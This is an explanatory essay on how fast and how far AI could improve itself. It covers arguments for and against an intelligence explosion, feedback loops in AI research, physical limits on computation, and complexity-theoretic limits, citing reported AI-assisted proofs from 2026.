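# How Fast and How Far Could AI Improve Itself? Limits on Intelligence and on AI-Driven Research

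## What does it mean for AI to speed up its own development?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. Humans may do nearly all of the work, some of it, or none. A strong enough version of the process could produce an intelligence explosion, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. A weak version would only make AI research somewhat quicker or cheaper.

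Writers use these terms differently. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use "intelligence explosion" only for AI capabilities becoming infinite in finite time, which is possible in a mathematical model but not in reality. So one author can call an intelligence explosion impossible and another can call it likely, even if they agree on the facts.

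### How AI research works

A modern AI system is a large network of adjustable numbers. In training, computers run enormous amounts of data through the network and adjust the numbers until its outputs improve. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, begins by learning to predict text word by word. The largest training runs can take three months or more. After training, the numbers stay fixed, and the company runs the model for each request, such as answering a question or writing code. Engineers call this inference. The company can run as many copies at once as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level in AI research and needed as much computing power to run as today's systems, the chips of a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

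The research behind a new model goes in a cycle. A researcher has an idea, such as a change to the network's structure or a new way to select training data, and a programmer turns it into code. The team tests it on a small model first, because a full-size run occupies a great many chips for months, which is too much to commit to an untested idea. Ideas that pass go into a large training run. The team then evaluates the finished model, and its failures suggest what to try next. The small experiments can mislead, because a method that helps a small model may do little for a large one. How far researchers can extrapolate from one to the other is still an open question.

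The work uses labour, compute and data. Labour means the people or AI systems that think up ideas, write code and judge results. Compute means the computing hardware and the operations it performs. Cunningham and colleagues divide compute by whether it trains the final model, runs experiments, or runs the AI systems that help with the research. In that last use, labour and compute overlap, because AI labour runs on compute. A chip that is running an automated researcher cannot run that researcher's experiments at the same time.

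AI can improve through more compute or better software, which in this field means everything except the hardware: algorithms, data, training methods and tools. Software gains have been large. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 at text prediction by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

A company can use a gain in training efficiency to build the same model for less, or it can use the same compute to build a stronger one. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes OpenAI's step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly providing similar performance at lower cost. The difference matters more once models do research themselves, because a company can run more AI researchers if its models are cheaper to run, but it needs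 more capable models to get better researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

### Good's argument for an explosion

The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In outline, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
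2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make.

The claim that the machine could design better machines is hard to fault. It follows from the definition, so a critic can only deny that anyone will ever build such a machine. The definition does not establish that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. As Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains, an explosion needs a long chain of better machines, each designing the next. The gains along the chain must also stay large and come quickly.

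In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis, the thesis that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes several ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine would then still improve on its maker, as Good supposed, but even over endless generations the gains would leave intelligence only about 21 per cent above where it started.

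Chalmers fairly points out that proportionality need only hold for enough generations to get far beyond human level, not for ever. A hundred successive gains of 10 per cent amount to a nearly 14,000-fold increase.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) challenges the assumption that real gains would continue for that long. Thorstad grants, for the sake of discussion, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come near the human level of it. But many things grow fast for a while and then slow down, so a few years of rapid progress are weak evidence for rapid progress across many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Thorstad argues that the proponents carry the burden of proof and have not met it.

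Thorstad is right that Good's passage gives no evidence on this, but measurement can provide some. Cunningham and colleagues turn it into an empirical question: when AI capabilities rise by one unit, how much do the next generation's capabilities rise as a result?

A feedback loop needs only a machine that is good at AI research, not one that beats people at everything, as Good's does. Chalmers notes that in principle the process could start from a system far below human level overall, so long as it could improve itself or design better systems. AI might also become very good at improving AI while gaining much less skill at other work, which is why Cunningham and colleagues model "narrow" and "broad" capabilities separately.

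### Three feedback loops

One way AI can contribute to its own improvement is through the software loop. AI systems find better algorithms, data and training methods, which yield better AI systems on the same chips. If the stock of hardware stays fixed, this is a software-only loop.

A slower loop runs through chip design. AI already helps engineers design chips that do more operations for the same money or energy, and later AI systems train and run on those chips.

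The third loop produces more chips, along with the power stations and data centres needed to run them. AI could contribute directly, by automating factories, or indirectly, through the money it earns. Cunningham and colleagues model the indirect route, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more compute.

The software feedback loop is the fastest because nothing has to be built. Chan and colleagues observe that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas hardware improvements typically wait on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Like a new training method, a better chip design starts as a file, but it doesn't help AI until a factory has made the chips and someone has installed them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the passage from human-level to superhuman AI, similarly argues that any step requiring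 physical manipulation cannot go arbitrarily fast and will dampen the feedback loop.

Some software ideas can't take effect "almost at once" because they help only in a newly trained model, so they have to wait for the training run. Others can be used without that wait because they improve an existing model or make it cheaper to run. Even if the software loop runs quickly, each cycle may bring a smaller gain than the last, particularly if researchers need ever more compute to test their ideas and the supply of chips is not growing.

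### How high, how fast and when

People discussing self-improving AI often conflate how capable it can become, how quickly it can get there, and when the rise begins. A level limit caps how capable a system can become, while a rate limit caps how fast its capability can grow. A system could improve quickly but level off early, or improve slowly and eventually become far more capable.

Two imaginary technologies both start at a capability of 1. The slow one can improve by at most 10 per cent a year, up to a limit of 1,000,000. The fast one doubles every month until it reaches its limit of 8 after three months. Even at its maximum rate, the slow one reaches only about 2.6 after ten years, passes the fast one during the twenty-second year, and takes about 145 years to reach its limit. The fast technology is therefore the greater concern for anyone planning for the next decade, despite its lower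 limit.

Few people in this debate deny that there is a limit to how far AI can improve. Chan and colleagues write that any acceleration must eventually fade as progress meets computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. If the limit is many orders of magnitude above today's systems, growth could be explosive across an enormous range before it levels off. The fact that growth must end is therefore an objection to explosive growth only if there is reason to think the limit is close.

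Exponential growth can be slow or fast, so a claim of exponential growth should include the rate. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, but only twenty years if the quantity doubles every two years.

Forecasters often express the rate of AI progress as a speed-up factor, which is the current pace divided by the pace in some earlier period. For example, making a year of progress in a month is a speed-up factor of 12. Forecasters need to state which earlier period they mean, because a year of progress at the 2020 pace may be quite different from a year at the 2026 pace.

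Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone now halve the compute needed to train a model of given ability roughly every 4.5 months. At twelve times that pace, the compute needed would halve about every eleven days, and one month would bring as much progress as a year does now. A full year would bring twelve years' progress, or 32 halvings, and would cut the compute needed by a factor of about four billion, if software has that much room left for improvement. A high speed-up factor can therefore last only if the level limit is far away, and a forecast of the factor is incomplete without a duration.

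A speed-up factor is also different from uplift, which is how many times more productive a researcher is with AI than without it. A programmer who writes code three times faster with AI still waits just as long for the training run to finish, so the project as a whole speeds up by less than three times.

Forecasts of when the rise will begin have a poor record. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Chalmers lists a later prediction, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, of a singularity (often another name for an intelligence explosion) by 2021. Good was wrong about the date, but that doesn't refute his argument that an ultraintelligent machine would quickly lead to better ones.

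In late 2026, AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and OpenAI has a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Full automation, when AI can do every task in AI research without human labour, has not arrived. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration on their own, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

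## What limits does physics set on a thinking machine?

Any computer stores information in matter, uses energy to change that information, and sends signals between its parts. Physics limits all three. These limits apply to operations and memory. Whether more operations bring more intelligence is a separate question.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

A bit is a single 0 or 1. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one must release heat. If a memory cell could hold either 0 or 1 and the computer resets it to 0, two possible states become one. The cell's entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, has fallen. Total entropy can't fall, so it has to rise by at least as much in the surroundings, as heat. The minimum is

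E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The cost falls with temperature, and Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, calculates that it is a hundred times lower at 3 kelvin, the temperature of deep space.

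Today's chips use far more energy than the minimum for erasing one bit. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin processors at 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on eight-bit numbers. Dividing the power by the rate gives 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is 50 million times that minimum.

That comparison slightly overstates the gap, because an ordinary operation takes in two eight-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses at least eight bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. This makes the minimum for the whole operation 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules and reduces the gap to a factor of 5 million, or 6.7 orders of magnitude.

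*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) attributes much of the extra energy to reliability and wiring. (CMOS is the technology of nearly all modern chips.) Heat disturbs memory cells, so storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum. Even a very lean circuit for multiplying two four-bit numbers switches about 30 transistors. Moving data takes even more energy. Sending one bit across a chip takes about four times as much as a whole sixteen-bit operation, and fetching one from memory takes about thirty times as much.

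Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit assumes that the erasure works. *Beating the Landauer's limit by trading energy with uncertainty* (Gammaitoni, 2011) showed that a switch can use less energy if its designer accepts some uncertainty about its state. This might be somewhat useful for neural networks, which already run well on imprecise numbers.

### What reversible computing would change

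Landauer's minimum applies only when a computer loses information. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the output always determines the input, and there is no minimum energy use. The operation AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so some information is lost.

Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely with reversible operations, as Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, and it returns the energy to a store instead of giving it off as heat. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) calls this the only way around Landauer's limit and notes that classical physics sets no known minimum on the energy such a computer needs.

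Even a reversible computer would dissipate some energy. Correcting an error is irreversible, because many wrong states have to become one right state. Sandberg adds that such a computer can't generally undo what it learns from the outside world.

Reversible machines also save the most energy when they run slowly. In a later essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg estimates that slowing one kind of logic to 3 per cent of its full speed cuts its power use by a factor of 1,000. A thousand slow devices could therefore do about thirty times as much work as one fast device using the same power.

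At present, reversible computing would cost more than it saved. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100, an earlier NVIDIA processor, cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Saving that electricity would not come close to covering the price of a thousand such chips. Reversible computing would become attractive only if chips became very cheap compared with energy, or if heat prevented engineers from building more ordinary chips.

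### How fast a given amount of energy can compute

Even a computer that gives off no heat has a maximum speed. To compute, it has to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes at least

t = h / 4E

where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and E is the system's average energy above the lowest it could have.

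The proof starts from the fact that a quantum state is a combination of energy levels, each of which oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The system reaches a fully different state only when these oscillations reduce its overlap with the starting state to zero. Margolus and Levitin show that this can't happen before t = h/4E, where E is the system's average energy. Earlier bounds used the spread of the energy instead, which left open the possibility that a system with little energy but a huge spread could compute arbitrarily fast. The new proof ruled this out.

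A system that flips back and forth between two states can reach this limit. A computer usually has to pass through a long series of different states, which makes each step take at least twice as long. Its maximum speed is therefore 2E/h, or about 3 × 10³³ operations a second for each joule. Few systems reach the single-step limit exactly. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all of them and finds that their quantum states must meet very restrictive conditions.

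Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar limit for each kilogram of matter. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Dividing that by Planck's constant gives Bremermann's limit of 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Lloyd reports that critics faulted the reasoning, partly for misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Even so, Bremermann's number is within a factor of two of the 2.7 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second that the Margolus–Levitin theorem allows for the same kilogram.

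### How much information fits in a space

The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits how much information a region can hold, given its radius R and the energy E inside it:

I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

Here, I is the number of bits, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and c is the speed of light. The bound exists because particles with limited energy in a limited space have a limited range of positions and speeds, and quantum uncertainty limits how finely that range can be divided into distinguishable states. The maximum is about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per kilogram per metre of radius.

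A one-kilogram sphere with a volume of one litre has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so the Bekenstein bound allows it to hold at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Ordinary matter holds far less. Only a black hole reaches the bound, and a one-kilogram black hole is so small that it can hold only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop

Seth Lloyd combined the limits on speed and memory in an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. It converts all its mass into energy and uses all of it to compute. Lloyd calculated that it could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. This is twice the Margolus–Levitin figure for a long series of states because Lloyd counts simple flips between two states, which can happen twice as fast.

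Lloyd estimated the memory at 2 × 10³¹ bits by treating the contents as pure radiation and counting the states it could be in. This is about eleven orders of magnitude below the Bekenstein bound for the same litre. The radiation would be at nearly 600 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion.

The laptop would also have to clear its errors. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, this would take a flow of 4 × 10²⁶ watts through the machine, about the total output of the Sun.

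Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each held one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Sandberg explains that molecules could not go much faster because the energy involved in each change would exceed the energy of the bonds that hold them together.

Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter would perform about fifteen orders of magnitude more operations per second than the Rubin data centre, even if each of the data centre's arithmetic operations counts as ten thousand elementary ones. But if each of the kilogram's operations erased a bit at room temperature, it would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An irreversible computer would therefore reach the limit on heat long before the limit on speed.

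### Why a larger machine is slower as a whole

No signal can travel faster than light, so the parts of a large machine have to wait for signals from one another. Light travels only 16 centimetres in one H100 clock cycle, the basic tick that times the chip's operations. The table shows the least time a signal could take to cross each of three machines.

| Machine | Width | Crossing time at the speed of light | H100 clock cycles in that time |
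|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 2.9 cm | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.2 |
| Large data centre | 1 km | 3.3 microseconds | 6,100 |
| Planet-sized computer | 12,000 km | 0.04 seconds | 73 million |

Signals in a real chip travel more slowly than light. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* assumes that they cross it at a tenth of the speed of light.

The delay limits how often all the parts of a large machine can combine their results, but not how many operations the machine can do in total. If every step needed a signal from one side of the planet-sized computer to the other, the computer could take only 25 steps a second, however fast its chips were. One long chain of reasoning that needed the whole machine at every step would therefore be extremely slow, but thousands of AI researchers working on separate problems would hardly be slowed at all.

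The human brain also has signal delays, but its parts are much slower. Signals take from a few milliseconds to a tenth of a second to cross it, and its neurons fire at most about 100 times a second. Sandberg estimates that a mind running at human speed could extend across 30,000 kilometres before the speed of light constrained it. By the same reasoning, a mind running a million times faster would have to fit within 30 metres. Sandberg suggests that a larger mind could do fast work in small local parts and coordinate them through slower, higher levels, much as the brain does.

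Heat also gets harder to remove as a machine grows, because its volume increases faster than its surface. In Sandberg's later essay, a solid ball of processors giving off 100 watts per cubic centimetre, cooled only by radiation from its surface, would get hot enough to melt any molecular material at a radius of 29 centimetres. Pumped coolant helps, but the pipes take up space and lengthen signal delays.

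Sandberg worked out a design for a very large imaginary computer called Zeus, a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and nearly twice the mass of the Earth. Connections fill almost the whole interior, and the processors form a layer just over a kilometre thick at the surface. Zeus could perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second. At its working temperature of 4 kelvin, however, it could get rid of only enough heat for 2.6 × 10³² bit erasures a second, or about one for every 40 million billion operations, so almost all of its computing would have to be reversible.

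### How much room is left in practice

Engineers won't build Zeus any time soon, so forecasters need estimates of what better technology could plausibly reach. Forethought offers some in a short note that it calls rough. The note measures progress in effective compute, the amount of computing that would give the same result with today's software. It leaves aside legal, social and economic obstacles.

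For software, Forethought starts from the human brain, which it estimates performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. At its rated speed, the Rubin data centre could do as many in 24 minutes. Before OpenAI released GPT-6, Forethought assumed that training it would take 10²⁹ operations, which would take the same data centre four and a half years. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the brain would be 100,000 times as efficient at learning.

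Better software might also outperform the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and biology limited what evolution could produce. Forethought estimates that such gains could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The brain is good evidence that much more efficient learning is possible, but the estimated gap of five orders of magnitude is uncertain. If a model matched a person after 10²⁷ operations, the gap would shrink to three orders. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before the person learned anything, so software might have to learn some of that structure.

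The allowance for beating the brain, which comes from Davidson and Houlden's report *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, has even weaker support. In a comment on the report, Davidson described the method as asking various people how large such gains might be and then having others review the answers. Davidson called the estimates of the limits "especially speculative".

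The brain's advantage over computers seems to come from how it learns rather than from using less energy per operation. A total of 10²⁴ operations over thirty years is about 10¹⁵ per second. At roughly 20 watts, the brain would perform about 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. NVIDIA rates the Rubin data centre at 2 × 10¹³ per joule when it runs models with four-bit numbers. The two figures differ by less than a factor of three, although estimates of the brain's operations are uncertain by orders of magnitude.

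Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude with current methods, and by about six if chips approach Landauer's limit. The lower figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who repeatedly sampled from plausible ranges for the energy used by transistors and wires. Their central estimate is that CMOS chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

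The higher figure assumes that an eight-bit operation needs to erase only about ten bits, each at the minimum possible energy. Nobody has a design for such a chip. Even the most optimistic transistor figures that Ho and colleagues considered, for simpler four-bit operations, fall short of Forethought's ceiling by a factor of about thirty. The six orders of magnitude are best read as an upper limit for irreversible computing rather than a forecast, and reversible computing could exceed that limit.

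Forethought estimates the limit on chip production from how much energy could go to AI chips. It estimates that these chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity in early 2025. That share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000 times. Together, these increases give a factor of 300,000, which Forethought reports as about five orders of magnitude. Collecting all the Sun's light in space would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

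The physics of the space estimate is simple, because the Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. It is far less certain whether anyone could build the collectors, or how long that would take. The hundredfold rise in AI's share is also a guess, and AI's growth since early 2025 has already accounted for part of that rise.

Because these gains multiply, their orders of magnitude add. Software and chip technology together would give about 18 orders of magnitude. Chip production would raise the total to about 23 with energy from Earth, or 32 with the Sun's entire output. The software estimate is the least reliable of the three, but it matters most for the software-only loop, which has no other source of growth.

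### What the bounds rule out

The physical bounds rule out infinite capability, so any growth curve that reaches infinity at a finite date must stop fitting before that date. Such a curve could still describe the earlier growth well, as Forethought points out in its paper on the mathematics of intelligence explosions. Exponential growth can't continue forever either. Even growth of 32 orders of magnitude takes only 106 doublings, or about a century at one doubling a year.

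The physical limits are too far away to help much in predicting the next few years. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 per cent a year. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years, and approaching Landauer's limit would take about 45.

Software could reach its limit sooner if AI speeds up the research. At the present pace of one halving every 4.5 months, 12 orders of magnitude of improvement would take about 15 years, and at twelve times that pace they would take 15 months. If software could only ever match the brain, and five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000) remained, the improvement would take about six years at the present pace or six months at the faster one.

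None of this makes the faster pace likely, and other obstacles could slow progress long before physics does.

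## Would more computing power always bring more intelligence?

A faster computer can take more steps in the same time, but some problems can't be solved in any number of steps. Others need so many steps that a faster computer barely helps, and some depend on facts that nobody can calculate. Better hardware can't remove these limits because they come from the problems themselves. They limit self-improvement only if making better AI requires solving such problems.

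### Problems that no program can solve

The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and does the opposite of whatever it predicts. The first program's prediction about the second would then be wrong, so no program can always predict correctly.

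Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. Yampolskiy points out in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* that a system trying to improve itself by searching through all possible programs could therefore have no general test for whether a program is very intelligent.

But a checker that is allowed to answer "don't know" can still be right about a great many programs. AI researchers also work with a system they already know, rather than an arbitrary program. They change it and measure how well the new version performs. Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed for a purpose avoid the problem Rice's theorem raises.

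Some definite numbers are also out of reach. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the longest that any machine of a certain simple type, with n internal states, can run before it stops, not counting machines that never stop. About a decade ago, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, and Adam Yedidia showed that the value of BB(8000) can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, a collection of blog posts, reports that a rapid series of AI-assisted results in October 2026 proved the same for BB(230), a much lower limit than anyone had proved before.

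### Problems that outgrow any computer

For problems that a program can solve, the computing time needed depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Suppose a computer that can just manage a problem of size 50 is replaced by one that is a thousand times faster.

| Steps for a problem of size n | Largest size before | Largest size after |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 50 | 1,581 |
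| n³ | 50 | 500 |
| 2ⁿ | 50 | 60 |

In the last row, the computing power needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem. By Forethought's estimates of the physical limits, hardware could provide at most about 20 orders of magnitude more computing power, even if AI used the Sun's entire output. That would raise the largest problem AI could solve from size 50 to size 116.

The class P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists call these problems easy. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, whether or not they are easy to find. For example, a Sudoku can take hours to solve, but checking a completed one takes seconds. Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same, although most specialists believe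 they differ.

An old argument in online debates about AI holds that computational complexity limits self-improvement. Designing a better algorithm means searching through an enormous number of candidates. If P ≠ NP in a strong sense, so that the hardest searches take exponential time, each improvement might need many times more computation than the last. This would limit a software-only loop most, since an AI that could also build new hardware would have much more room to improve.

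The usual reply is that these limits may lie far above human performance. People face the same limits, and they still designed today's AI. Complexity theory mostly describes the worst case, and nobody has shown that intelligent behaviour requires exact answers to the hardest cases.

Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* shows how much easier it can be to find a nearly perfect answer than to prove that an answer is perfect. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 0.01% too long. His route would already have been good enough for a delivery company, but proving that it was the shortest possible took until May 2004. The full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

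However, good approximations aren't always easy to find. In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns systems of simple equations. Even when some solution satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1 per cent is as hard as any problem in NP. According to Aaronson, the result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is just as hard. This strengthens the argument for a cap, but it concerns the worst case and matters only if P ≠ NP.

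### What the other proofs of 2026 changed

The Exponential Time Hypothesis made the "strong sense" of P ≠ NP precise. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no values for n variables that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition can be satisfied in any of three ways. The hypothesis held that the time needed grows exponentially with n. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in October 2026 that their models had disproved it.

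OpenAI's algorithm can even count all the solutions exactly while using only a polynomial amount of memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. Aaronson gives the running time as roughly

exp(n / √log n)

The square root of the logarithm grows extremely slowly. With a million variables, it is only 3.7, and the formula gives more than 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ steps if we ignore constant factors. The new algorithm therefore doesn't make large worst cases practical, although the argument for a cap has lost its most precise premise. It also doesn't show that P = NP, because its running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

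Earlier that month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two hypotheses about problems already known to be in P. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points. For decades, the best known methods took about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for APSP. The new ones take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995.

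Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm behind both results. It multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers) when only some entries of the product are needed. Fast methods normally calculate every entry, but Claude's algorithm adapts one of them to skip the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Earlier researchers had shown how to convert both 3SUM and shortest paths into this matrix problem, mainly to argue that it must be hard. Because it turned out to be easier than they thought, the same conversions gave faster algorithms for all the other problems.

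The savings are tiny. For a million numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves about 1 per cent of the steps, again ignoring constant factors, and it would halve them only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. These results have no bearing on P versus NP, but they weaken a common argument for limits, that good researchers have looked for a faster method and failed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success.

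In November, OpenAI and Anthropic each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains the result using two similar-looking quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Large determinants are easy to calculate, but the proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate large permanents in a polynomial number of steps.

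No future AI will find a way around this limit within those rules. But an ordinary program can do more than add and multiply, so the result doesn't establish that P ≠ NP, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* notes.

Root.cz also describes a result about matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in neural networks. The school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two tables with n rows and n columns. OpenAI proved that a method exists that takes about n^2.25 steps, and that no method can have a lower exponent within the standard model of arithmetic. For n = 10,000, this would be up to a thousand times fewer steps than the school method, if the constant factors were equal and the new method ran well on real chips.

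P versus NP is still unsolved. In October, Aaronson noted that OpenAI's large release of results did not include a solution, "surely not for lack of trying". By late November, he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. Such a proof would confirm that some worst cases are hard, but it would not show that AI research runs into them. If P = NP, the search for better AI designs could become much easier, although Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) cautions that a proof might not supply a method fast enough to use.

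### Prediction and experiment

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, an initial error of a becomes a × 2^(t/d) after t days. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerable maximum b. Solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

T = d × log₂(b / a)

Suppose errors double every two days, the initial measurements are accurate to 0.1 degrees, and the forecast is useful until it is wrong by 3.2 degrees. The error can double five times, so the forecast is useful for ten days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate allow about ten more doublings, which extends this to 30 days. Another thousandfold improvement extends it to 50. A useful forecast for a year ahead would need measurements about 10⁵³ times more accurate than the original ones.

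A faster computer doesn't improve the measurements. The formula also overestimates how predictable real weather is, because very small disturbances tend to grow faster than large ones.

Chaos probably matters less for AI research than for weather forecasting. If researchers train a network twice from different random starting numbers, the final numbers differ but the performance is usually similar. Researchers need to predict the performance, which is much more stable than the final numbers.

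In his Forethought paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions, Toby Ord observes that other agents can be as hard to predict as chaotic systems. He adds that even an optimal reasoner could lose an unbalanced game. For example, a perfect chess player who starts without a queen may well lose to a strong human.

Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments. If two theories fit all the existing data equally well, thinking harder won't show which is true. Intelligence can still reduce the number of experiments needed. If there are a thousand equally likely explanations and exactly one is right, a researcher who tests them one at a time may need 999 experiments. A cleverer researcher, who designs each experiment to rule out about half of the remaining explanations, needs at most ten. But no one can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten yes-or-no experiments, because nine have only 512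 possible combinations of results.

Sebastian Benthall made a more general argument about prediction in response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of an intelligence explosion. Benthall modelled an agent that starts with some beliefs and updates them on evidence by the rules of probability. Those rules determine the best prediction the agent can make from its data. A better algorithm can get closer to that prediction or reach it faster, but can't improve on it. He concluded that the barriers to an explosion through better algorithms alone were prohibitively high.

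The model shows that algorithmic improvement must stop somewhere, but not that it must stop near human level. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, no one can predict more than 70 per cent of its tosses on average. Someone who already gets 69 per cent right can barely improve, but someone who gets 50 per cent right can improve a lot. Benthall's argument would need evidence of how close today's systems are to the limit on the tasks that matter for AI research. The argument does give a good reason not to assume that improvement stays equally difficult, because gains must get harder as a system nears its limit.

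### Felten's logarithm

In 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten suggested that self-improvement might lead to hardly any acceleration, using computer chess as an example. Over more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill, rose in a nearly straight line. Perhaps designing better machines works the same way, so that the rate of improvement is proportional only to the logarithm of the designer's intelligence.

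If I is intelligence, and time T is in suitable units, this means

dI/dT = log I

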